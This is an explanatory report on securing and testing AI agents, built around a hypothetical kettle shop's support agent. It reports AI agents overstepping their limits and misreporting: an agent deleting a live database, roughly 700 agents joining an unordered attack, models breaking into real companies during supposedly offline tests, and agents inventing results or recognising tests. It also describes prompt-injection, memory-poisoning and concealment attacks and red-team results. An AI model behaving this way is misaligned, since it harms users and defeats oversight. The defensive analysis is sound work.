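Agents act with real authority, but this hardly sets them apart, since payroll software does too. The operator also chooses how much authority an agent has. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a stronger one in a tightly restricted environment. Authority is still a necessary part of the argument, because an outsider's ability to steer an agent would matter much less if the agent could do nothing.

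The third premise applies even to an agent with a short list of tools, because nobody can list all the ways of combining them. The shop's support agent has three tools, and the harness can refuse anything else. But in ten steps, the agent can call those three in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences, even before counting the different inputs to each call. Some harmful combinations consist entirely of permitted actions, such as reading a customer's record and then opening a web address that contains the customer's phone number. As Tallam points out, most authorisation systems cannot represent a plan, so they can't reject such a combination before it starts.

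Conventional software, like agents, is too complicated to test exhaustively, but its developers can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code and correct them. An agent may act differently on what looks like the same request, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners attribute to randomness in the model, differences in context and changes in the agent's surroundings. So a team can limit an agent's individual actions but can't predict the sequence of actions it will take.

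The fourth premise is weaker than it sounds, because security logs have never recorded motives. When an employee runs a strange query, an investigator has to ask them why. An agent can leave better evidence than an employee's answer if the harness keeps it, but existing tools mostly don't collect it, and endpoint software in particular has large gaps. Li and colleagues note that the agents they studied write their session records to files that the agents' own tools can change. The premise is therefore a good reason to collect more records, but it doesn't show that an agent's behaviour can't be investigated.

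### Scripts, software robots and service accounts

Organisations gave software broad access long before they had agents. For decades, administrators have run scripts with full control of servers. Robotic process automation uses software robots to operate other programs through their screens, for example to copy figures from invoices into an accounting system. Cloud service accounts have long given other programs standing access to storage and databases.

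All of these have led to familiar problems. Accounts collect permissions that nobody removes, credentials outlive the projects they were for, and the person who set everything up leaves the company. An organisation that never dealt with these problems for its scripts will have them with agents too, and the same remedies will help.

The important difference between an agent and a script is that the agent may use permissions it doesn't need. A nightly reporting script may run under an account that can delete every customer record, but it won't delete any because its author never wrote a delete command. The excess permission stays unused until an attacker steals the credential or changes the script. An agent with the same account might delete records because it followed an instruction in an email, or because deleting one seemed to clear an error. Organisations have often given scripts careless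 access without suffering harm, but doing the same with agents is riskier.

Software robots and agents also respond differently to obstacles. If a supplier redesigns its website, a robot will probably stop or type into the wrong box, and someone will have to repair the robot. An agent will look for another way to finish the task. Companies buy agents partly for this persistence, but the Replit and gym cases show that an agent's workaround can do more harm than a failed task.

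Rashid Feroze, head of security engineering at the company CRED, told Senior Executive's *AI Agents* that the most dangerous choice is granting broad access through permission models built for humans, rather than broad access itself. In his view, service accounts are designed for a human pace. Scripts have always worked faster than people, though, so judgement separates agents from older automation better than speed does. The author of a script decides in advance what it will do, and a colleague can check those decisions by reading the code. An agent's model makes many of those decisions after the review.

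This suggests using scripts where the steps are known. The shop could use a script to answer tickets that are only about where an order is, and keep the agent for tickets that need interpretation. Fewer hostile emails would then reach a model that can choose its own actions.

### The OWASP Top 10 for agents

OWASP is a non-profit community best known for its list of the most serious security risks in web applications. In December 2025 it published a similar list for agents, with input from more than 100 contributors. John Sotiropoulos, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement that agents bring "a fundamentally new threshold of security challenges" (OWASP, 2025). Many of the companies that contributed to or endorsed the list sell protection for agents, so they benefit if customers think the risks are new.

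The table sorts its entries, most of them familiar, by how closely each resembles an older problem. The descriptions follow the working definitions in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Nearest older problem | How close it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone abuses credentials, delegated authority or inherited access | Stolen passwords and accounts with too much access | Close: the same controls work |
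| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs where none should, or escapes its isolation | Flaws that let outsiders run code on a server | Close: isolation works whoever wrote the code |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, replays or alters a message between agents | Forged network traffic | Close: encryption and signatures protect both |
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent | SQL injection and the confused deputy | Amplified: the model has no built-in boundary to enforce |
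| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool unsafely | Misuse of legitimate administration tools | Amplified: the agent chooses both the tool and its inputs |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component is hostile or compromised | Tampered software packages | Amplified: text can do harm without any code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored material affects later work | Hostile code saved on a website | Amplified: nobody can reliably make the text harmless |
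| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A fault spreads to other agents or systems | Outages that spread through connected servers | Amplified: a false answer can look like a valid one |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts wrong or deceptive output and acts on it | Phishing and over-reliance on automation | Amplified: the agent can supply a convincing reason |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its purpose or authority | A reckless or dishonest employee | No close counterpart in software |

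By this count, three entries have close counterparts in software, six are old problems that agents amplify, and one has no close counterpart. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) supports some of these classifications. In the first version of its taxonomy, Microsoft classed injection through outside content, memory poisoning and bypassing human approval as existing failures that agents make materially worse.

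Memory poisoning is an example of amplification. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares it with stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves hostile code on a website, for instance in a comment, and the site sends it to later visitors' browsers. Ordinary indirect injection is more like reflected cross-site scripting, which works only when the victim's own request brings the hostile content back. The analogy is good, but the website's remedy doesn't work for agents. A website can convert the special characters in a comment so that browsers display the code instead of running it. An agent's notes are in ordinary language, and no such conversion would let a model understand them but keep it from following them.

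Unlike the table, Microsoft calls supply-chain attacks on agents novel, because a compromised component's descriptions can change an agent's behaviour without altering any program. Some malicious skills do work this way, but OWASP's entry also covers attacks that use entirely conventional methods. In March 2026, a version of LiteLLM containing a backdoor was available for three hours on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Many agent frameworks use LiteLLM to connect to language models, and there were nearly 47,000 downloads in that time, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Security teams could have defended against this attack exactly as they would against any other tampered package.

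Faults that spread between agents are harder to classify as new or old. Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems, argues that these cascades are categorically different from older ones, which follow well-defined protocols and leave predictable signs. That is true of many outages, and engineers can often stop one by cutting off a server that returns errors. But a false statement from an agent may produce no error. The six agencies describe a case in which agents under strain invent results and other agents accept them as true. Still, wrong figures have long spread between spreadsheets and databases in businesses, so these faults seem better described as an old problem amplified than as a new one.

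Rogue Agents is the hardest entry to match, but not all of it is new. The working definition includes agents operated by an attacker, and attackers commonly use powerful tools. The unfamiliar part is harm that nobody instructed the agent to cause, like the deletion of the Replit database. Ordinary bugs also do damage without an attacker, but an agent may also look for ways around a restriction to finish a task. Kumar and colleagues list 38 events in which a generative AI system acted harmfully or dangerously without an attacker, 34 of which did real harm. Their employer sells agent security, and a collection of published events can't show how often such failures happen, but it is enough to show that they do happen.

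The table would look different if it sorted remedies instead of attacks. Li and colleagues regard indirect injection as an old attack on a system that lacks the usual protections, and argue that it needs no new theory. They compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Agents had essentially the same mechanism in only 11 cases and lacked 65, most of them protections. Most of these judgements rest on documentation and design, not tests, but they fit the history of agents well. In about three years, developers added functions such as running programs and storing files, but mostly left out the protections that operating systems had acquired over decades.

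Adding those protections now is not always straightforward. Li and colleagues identify five problems for which the operating-system defence depends on something agents lack:

- The agent can alter the log that investigators would rely on.
- A resumed session trusts whatever is in its saved file.
- The agent has no clock that outside information cannot influence.
- Error messages arrive as ordinary text, so whoever writes them can influence the agent's next action.
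- Tokens cost money, so an attacker who wastes them also runs up a bill.

The last risk is new only by comparison with operating systems, since cloud customers who pay for each request have faced it for years. Error messages are a better example of a real change. At the shop, a failed request to a courier's website could return a page written to mislead the agent, whereas a script would normally read only the error code and stop.

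The OWASP list has limits as a planning tool. Kumar and colleagues gave more than one code to 350 of the 451 events within its scope, so a team can't treat the entries as ten separate jobs. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents a rival framework, says the list lacks detail on how attacks appear and is hard to turn into controls. The evidence behind the list was also uneven at first. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), said the risks were not theoretical but named incidents for only six of the ten entries. OWASP's 2026 report on agent security goes much further in linking its categories to known vulnerabilities and breaches, according to Help Net Security.

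### What the critics reject

In October 2026, TechRadar published opposing opinion articles on this question two days apart. *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security* (Cooke, 2026) presented autonomy as a source of new risks. *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) argued that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

A lot of evidence supports Cosgrove's position. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift breach used stolen tokens and did not need to mislead a model. Replit's agent could delete a live database only because it had access to it. Even the Hugging Face intrusion looks partly like a failure of ordinary precautions. Lorica regards the disabled safety filters and weak network isolation as decisions about architecture and configuration. ISACA's *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat* likewise counts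 inherited access among the biggest risks. A company with little time for agent security would probably gain most by reducing that access.

EchoLeak is the best counterexample. Copilot kept to its user's permissions, so an access review might have found nothing wrong. Those permissions don't explain how a stranger's email could use them, which was possible because text can steer an agent. Similarly, weak isolation explains how OpenAI's agents got out in the intrusion at Hugging Face, but not why about 700 of them joined an attack that no person had ordered. Cosgrove's headline is wrong if it means that agents create no new risk, but it may well be right about where most of the damage comes from.

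The six agencies advise against a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other systems, so established security principles should cover agents too. Even Tallam, a critic of current authorisation systems, agrees that the principles are old and traces them to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder.

But the agencies accept most of the case for separate treatment. They warn that security tools for agents have gaps and that governance methods designed for people don't always suit software. They say that analysing an agent's components one by one is not enough, because faults often arise from how the components interact. They also call for evaluations designed for agents, and for monitoring that compares an agent's current objectives with approved ones. A team that followed this advice would assess and monitor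 agents in ways it does not use for a payroll system. *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI*, from the security company Recorded Future, similarly combines the two views. It recommends managing agents' permissions like those of other software and users, but warns that hidden instructions are a risk specific to AI.

The agencies reject only the organisational conclusion that agents need a discipline of their own, and the four premises don't support it. A separate agent-security team might concentrate on the model and miss stolen tokens, as the Drift customers' teams could have done. An existing team with no new methods might approve Copilot's permissions and never test what a hostile email could do with them. Most companies would do better to assign the new tests and records to the team that already controls accounts and investigates incidents.

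A small company may have nobody else to do this work. If the kettle shop has one administrator, that person can review the support agent's database account as they would a script's. They would then have to send the agent hostile test emails and check that each database query in the log can be traced to the ticket and the text that led to it.

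## How an agent deployment is tested

In a proper assessment, testers first identify the harm the agent could do, then design tests around it. If the kettle shop's administrator just sent the support agent a dozen hostile emails and the agent ignored them all, the administrator would have learned little. The emails may have been poor, and a different email or a misleading page on the courier's website might have worked.

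### The model and the deployment

Developers test how well a new model resists prompt injection and publish the results in its system card, a safety report released with the model. The results help a company choose a model, but they are a weaker guide to the security of the company's own agent, because the agent combines the model with instructions, tools, permissions and filters that the developer never saw.

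The same model can be much easier to hijack in one deployment than in another. VentureBeat compared figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts to hijack the model failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 78.6% figure only to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reported that safeguards for a later model, Opus 4.8, cut the success rate in a web browser from about 31% to 0.5%. A company that built its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 without those safeguards could not rely on the lower figure.

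The shop can't retrain the model, but it controls most of the rest of the deployment. If the model follows instructions in a hostile email but the database blocks access to another customer's record, the deployment passes the test. The testers should still record the model's failure, because the protection disappears as soon as somebody widens the database account's access.

### An assessment from start to finish

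Testers begin by mapping what the agent reads, what it holds and what it can do. For the support agent, the map covers its whole attack surface and every action its tools allow. Testers have to build the map from the running system, because a developer might describe the database tool as an order lookup, and testers would learn only from its output that it returns four years of purchases.

Testers commonly start with a public catalogue of threats. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems and groups them by aim, such as gaining access or getting data out. It also has case studies of real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. The testers check where on the map each technique could apply. Poisoning a model's training data is mostly a problem for the shop's supplier, while indirect prompt injection applies to everything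 the agent reads.

Uninstructed actions involve no attacker, so testers won't find tests for them in a catalogue of attackers' techniques. They can try to provoke such actions with a ticket the agent cannot resolve, or with two customers of the same name. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests of the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The tests used simulated email, project management and sales applications with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources, and every task had a safe solution. Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments and data leaks, was 3.4%, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

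For the support agent, a short plan might look like this:

| What the testers set up | What they look for | Where the evidence is | How bad it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile customer email | The agent looks up someone else's order | Database log | Serious, since a stranger's address could end up in the reply |
| A hostile page in place of the courier's | The agent sends customer data out in a web request | A test web server, which receives a phone number that exists only in a fake record | Very serious, since no employee reviews web requests |
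| A hostile delivery note | The agent saves a false rule about refunds | The saved note, and answers in later sessions | Moderate, but it lasts |
| An email demanding a refund | The agent promises one | The draft | Minor while staff read every draft |
| A ticket the agent can't resolve | The agent gets round a restriction | Tool log | Depends on what the agent can change |

The tests run on a copy of the agent with the same model, instructions and tools, but with invented customers, separate credentials and no route to real systems. This isolation makes the copy less realistic. The web tool is one of the things the shop most needs to test, so the testers would build a fake courier website inside the test network for the agent to visit. They should also check for themselves that the copy can't reach the internet, because Anthropic's models broke into real companies during four tests that the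 prompts had described as offline.

Testers have also given agents internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, used to do this as standard in its tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. A support agent is far less likely to attack anyone, but a test copy connected to the live database by mistake could still damage real orders.

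An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so each test needs many runs, and even a long string of failed attacks can't rule out that the attack sometimes works. If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 failures in a row, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but only for the emails they tried.

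The testers then judge each success by its consequences. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains why an average success rate is a poor guide. CAISI planted five tasks for an agent to find. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The agent carried out the planted task 57% of the time on average. It often ran a malicious program, which would have allowed many further attacks. The mass theft of files worked less often, but CAISI argues that a low rate is no reason to ignore harm on that scale.

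Any change to the model, tools or permissions calls for another round of tests. A newer model isn't always safer. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of known injection attacks, down from its predecessor's 0.998. This implies that the share of attacks getting through rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding. Protective instructions can also affect different models very differently. When OpenAI gave its models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate of unintended outcomes in the simulated workplace fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The shop could save its tests and run them automatically after every change, as programmers do with ordinary code.

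### Attackers who adapt

The numbers in CAISI's report are now mainly of historical interest because the model CAISI tested, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date, but the method still matters. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich, in which an agent doing an ordinary job comes across planted instructions. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo hijacked the agent 11% of the time.

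Red teamers from CAISI and the UK institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of tasks in one simulated office and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the examples it was developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, which the red teamers had not used when writing them. A company that relied on the earlier 11% figure would have badly underestimated its risk, even though the agent had not changed.

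Published test results can overstate how well a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tailored to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks, or weak automated attacks not designed for the defence. A security team considering a product that claims to block 99% of injections should therefore ask who attacked it and whether the attackers knew how it worked.

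### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in late 2025 in which participants could adapt their attacks against the leading models of the time. The UK institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped analyse the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. An earlier Gray Swan challenge, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also included direct attacks by users.

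The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the contestant wrote part of the outside material, such as an email or a code comment, that the agent was about to read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer to the user. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model judged the answer. The organisers gave the models random names so that contestants couldn't choose targets by reputation.

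Contestants hijacked every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Agents that used business tools, as the support agent does, were the most vulnerable. Attacks on them succeeded in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for coding agents. The correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance was weak and not statistically significant.

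Afterwards the organisers tried successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. One contestant's template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker may therefore not need to know which model the shop uses.

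Unlike most real attackers, contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the contestants' success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single exchange with the agent. That is reasonable given the contestants' extra information, but a more capable attacker could exceed the limit. OpenAI later ran its automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

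Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan has also opened a three-week bug bounty on complete production harnesses, which should be more informative for security teams because many of a deployment's protections are in the harness.

### Reading an attack success rate

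Testers have some freedom in choosing both the numerator and the denominator of an attack success rate. In the competition, contestants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Both rates are correct, but a reader who compares one test's rate per attempt with another's rate per submission can be misled by a factor of four.

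The results depend just as much on the definition of success. The published rates count an attack as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action and its answer hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the action only about 24% of the time when it took it, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. The shop would want the rate of harmful actions, because a customer's address has leaked whether or not the draft looks normal.

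A rate per attempt can also look reassuringly small to someone who forgets that attackers try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The attempts are probably not independent, though. If the model recognises one email as hostile, it will probably recognise a second copy too. A published 1% success rate may also be an average over very different attacks. Suppose an attacker knows ten kinds of email, nine that never work and one that works 10% of the time, for an average of 1%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and sends it 100 times has about a 10% chance of success, which is the chance of picking the kind that works. An attacker who sends ten of each kind has a 65% chance. Testers who repeat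 a single email can therefore make the shop look much more secure than it is.

The published results also depart from the formula. If attempts against the screen-operating Opus 4.6 agent had been independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have given a 79% chance of at least one success within eight tries. In practice, it took 200 tries to reach that rate. In CAISI's test, making 25 attempts at each of the five tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts with a 57% chance on every task would have made success almost certain. In the competition, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per scenario. If each had carried the same 0.5% chance of success, contestants would have been expected to beat the model in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat it in 13. Contestants spread their efforts unevenly, which explains some of the gap, but the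 model also seems to have been weak in some situations and very strong in others.

Attackers who learn from their failures raise the chance of a successful attack, since their fiftieth email may be much better than their first. Blocking the sender after ten suspicious emails lowers the chance again. The formula is still a useful warning about small percentages, but the shop should measure the chance over repeated, varied attempts instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

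### Results in the 2026 system cards

Developers increasingly report how often attacks succeed over several attempts, and these rates have fallen quickly. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its competitions in early 2026. When it tested GPT-6 Astra with them, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 reports 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

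OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal tests. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 8.5% because it is an average over single queries. A failure rate of 0.21% would grow to about 3% over 15 independent attempts, so repetition explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the attacks themselves. Gray Swan selected its attacks from human competitions, whereas OpenAI's internal tests used GPT-Red, and OpenAI had trained Astra to resist automated attacks of that kind.

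The figures show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra only if both companies used the same attacks and safeguards. OpenAI specifies that Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Comparisons used to be even harder. In the spring, VentureBeat complained that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only one kind of deployment and only known attacks, while Anthropic had tested four kinds against an attacker that adapted. Astra's card covers more kinds of deployment, since Gray Swan's attacks cover coding, business tools and agents that operate a screen.

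The Opus 5 card reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, compared with a 31% success rate against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. But by the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios fairly represent what attackers will try.

### What a fixed benchmark cannot show

A fixed benchmark runs the same attacks against every model, so it is easy to repeat and good for detecting whether a change has made an agent worse. It can't show how the agent would fare against an attacker who studies it. The attacks also become less useful for comparing models as models get better at resisting them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

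The attacks available to the public are a particularly weak sample. Gray Swan published the scenarios and judging system from its 2025 competition along with 95 successful attacks, but it chose ones that had worked against Qwen3 VL and failed against every closed model. This was responsible, because the published attacks give criminals little help. But a shop that tried them on a support agent running on one of those closed models would get a perfect score and learn almost nothing. Gray Swan gave the full set to the British and American institutes and keeps part of it from the developers so they can't train their models on the test.

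A benchmark may also leave out the situations that matter to a given company. Each test in the 2025 competition ended after one exchange, so it could not detect a planted memory that changes the agent's behaviour a week later. *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, uses longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The company describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model's score of zero on other benchmarks was partly due to the limits of those benchmarks.

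Models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, an automated judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audit covered behaviour in general, so the 43% may not apply to injection tests. Still, the shop's testers would be wise to give their invented customers plausible names, addresses and order histories, because obvious placeholders such as "Test Customer" could reveal the test to the agent.

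## The skills needed to assess agents, and who has them

The kettle shop's administrator could run most of the tests planned for the support agent without knowing how to train a model. They would need to read database permissions, write a convincing hostile email, and know how many attacks must fail before the result is meaningful. Most security teams can already do some of this, though few people can do all of it well.

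### Eight competences

| Competence | What an assessor must be able to do | What a conventional specialist already knows | What they must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and application security | Map what the agent reads, holds and can do, and who could misuse it | How to trace data through a system and find flaws in code | To treat any text the agent reads as a possible instruction |
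| Identity and access | Establish whose authority each action uses and what checks it | Accounts, tokens and least privilege | Delegation from a person to an agent to another agent |
| Model behaviour | Judge where the model is likely to fail | Usually little | How context, wording and a change of model alter what an agent does |
| Adversarial testing | Write attacks for this deployment and improve them when they fail | Penetration testing and phishing exercises | To attack through ordinary language, over several steps |
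| Statistics | Decide how many runs a test needs and what the result supports | Usually little | Repeated trials, confidence limits and attempts that aren't independent |
| Detection engineering | Write rules that pick out a harmful session among hundreds of normal ones | Log analysis and tuning alerts | To link each action to the request and text that came before it |
| Forensics | Reconstruct why the agent acted | Preserving evidence and building timelines | To read prompts, memory and tool records, and to distrust the model's own explanation |
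| Business process | Tell a harmful action from a normal one | Depends on the specialist | How the people who do the job handle unusual cases |

Five of the eight skills build on work that security teams already do. For example, an identity specialist knows how to find an account with too much access, and only needs to start checking who an agent was acting for when it used that access.

Model behaviour is newer to most teams, but an assessor can learn enough of it without studying data science. Ahmed AbuGharbia, an instructor at the security training company SANS Institute, says assessors need to understand how developers build AI applications, including how an agent takes in material, combines tools and gets its access, and to keep up with new tools and threats. The article promotes a course he teaches, but his main advice is to build an agent and experiment with it, which doesn't require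 the course. For instance, someone who has connected an assistant to the messaging service Telegram will know that it may answer anyone who messages it, and that pairing it with one trusted account removes most of that risk.

Statistics is easy to neglect because conventional testing needs little of it. A tester who breaks into a server once has proved that the flaw exists, and can usually do it again. A tester assessing an agent may have to explain to a manager why a long run of failed attacks proves little. The arithmetic is simple, but judging whether a set of attacks is varied enough takes more experience.

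Testers have to learn the business process from the people who do the work. The shop's support staff know that a free replacement is normal for a kettle that arrived cracked but suspicious for one bought three years ago. A tester who doesn't know this could report the first replacement as a failure and overlook the second.

Microsoft's AI red team made a similar case for mixed teams in January 2025, when it published lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. Simple attacks that required no knowledge of a model's internal mathematics often worked, and one flaw was an outdated video-processing component that an ordinary application tester might have found. But the team also needed experts to judge answers in fields such as medicine. The account predates most of the agents that businesses now run, so it is mainly of historical interest. Later results, such as those of CAISI's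 red teamers, suggest that skill in writing attacks matters a great deal.

### How official and professional bodies define the skills

NIST maintains the NICE Workforce Framework, the main public list of cybersecurity skills in the United States. The framework contains more than 2,200 short statements of tasks, knowledge and skills, which employers and colleges can use to write job descriptions and courses. It has included an AI security "competency area" since 2024, which at first had only a title and a description. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements to it.

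NIST also rewrote the description. The earlier wording, which CISA has published, covered protecting AI from attack, containing it where it is used, and countering the threat when the AI "or its users have malicious intent". The new wording covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the benefits while limiting the risks. The new wording suits the many employees who now work with AI, but the older wording is closer to an assessor's job.

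NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* describes the competency area as a broad, basic set of statements, distinct from work roles, which list the tasks a person would do. NIST planned to add AI tasks to existing and new roles, including tasks for securing AI against attack. The next update, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), added a role for managing supply-chain risk, which is useful for vetting agent skills and MCP servers, but no role for testing AI. An employer can therefore use the framework to plan basic training, but has to write its own job description for someone who will test agents by attacking them.

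The US Defense Department's framework, on the DoD Cyber Exchange, makes knowledge of AI security risks a core requirement for several roles outside security, including "AI Adoption Specialist", whose job is to support people who use AI. This is sensible because people in these roles may decide what an agent can access before the security team hears about it.

Professional bodies are still defining AI security jobs. ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies security professionals, is preparing an AI security certification. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, said in October that banks and hospitals still describe these jobs very differently (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*). He hopes a new ISC2 coalition will have its first hiring toolkits ready by spring 2027. The SANS Institute already offers a course on penetration testing of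 AI systems.

Job advertisements suggest that employers want people who can build and run agents more than people who can test them. The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Google, IBM and Microsoft, analysed advertisements in the G7 countries for Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*. Among advertisements for security jobs that mentioned agents, 55% listed automation in Python, 46% writing prompts and managing context, and 42% securing AI models. Only 27% listed AI red teaming and 24% model governance and evaluation. Statistics was not among the eight skills reported.

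The consortium also describes an emerging job, the AI forensics expert, who investigates AI systems after they fail or cause harm. The evidence includes prompt histories, output logs, training data and the model itself. A company that rents its model from a supplier would usually have only the prompt histories and output logs. The job is still rare, and the consortium based its profile on 197 advertisements in a year across all seven countries.

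### Analysing the whole system with STPA and CAST

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, to find faults that arise between an agent's parts. Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use it to find ways that a system could lose control of a dangerous situation even if no part of it breaks. An extension, STPA-Sec, covers deliberate attacks. Both can be applied to a system that has been designed but not yet built.

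Suppose the shop adopts the arrangement for tickets about presents, in which an employee can give the agent ten minutes' access to an order that someone else placed. An analysis would go through four steps:

1. Name the loss to prevent and the condition that could lead to it. The loss is a stranger learning a customer's address. The condition is that the agent can read an order while answering someone who has no right to know about it.
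2. Draw who controls what, and what each controller can see. The employee controls the agent's access, and the agent controls the database queries. The employee decides after reading the agent's summary of the ticket.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. The employee could grant access for the wrong person, grant it before checking who wrote, or leave it open while the agent reads the next stranger's email. Refusing access could also do harm if the agent then looked for a way round the refusal.
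4. Work out why each of these might happen. The employee might grant access for the wrong person because a hostile email had shaped the agent's summary.

In that last scenario, every part works as it should. The database enforces the permission, the agent summarises what it read, and the employee approves a request that looks reasonable. Testers who checked the three separately could pass them all. A simple remedy may be to show the employee the original email and the sender's address next to the summary.

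Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) applies the same reasoning after an incident. If an address did leak, investigators would ask why approving the request made sense to the employee at the time, and why the shop's other controls didn't prevent the leak. They might learn that a manager had been judging staff by how fast they cleared requests. If their report covered only the employee's mistake, the pressure to work fast would remain, and the next employee would probably make the same mistake.

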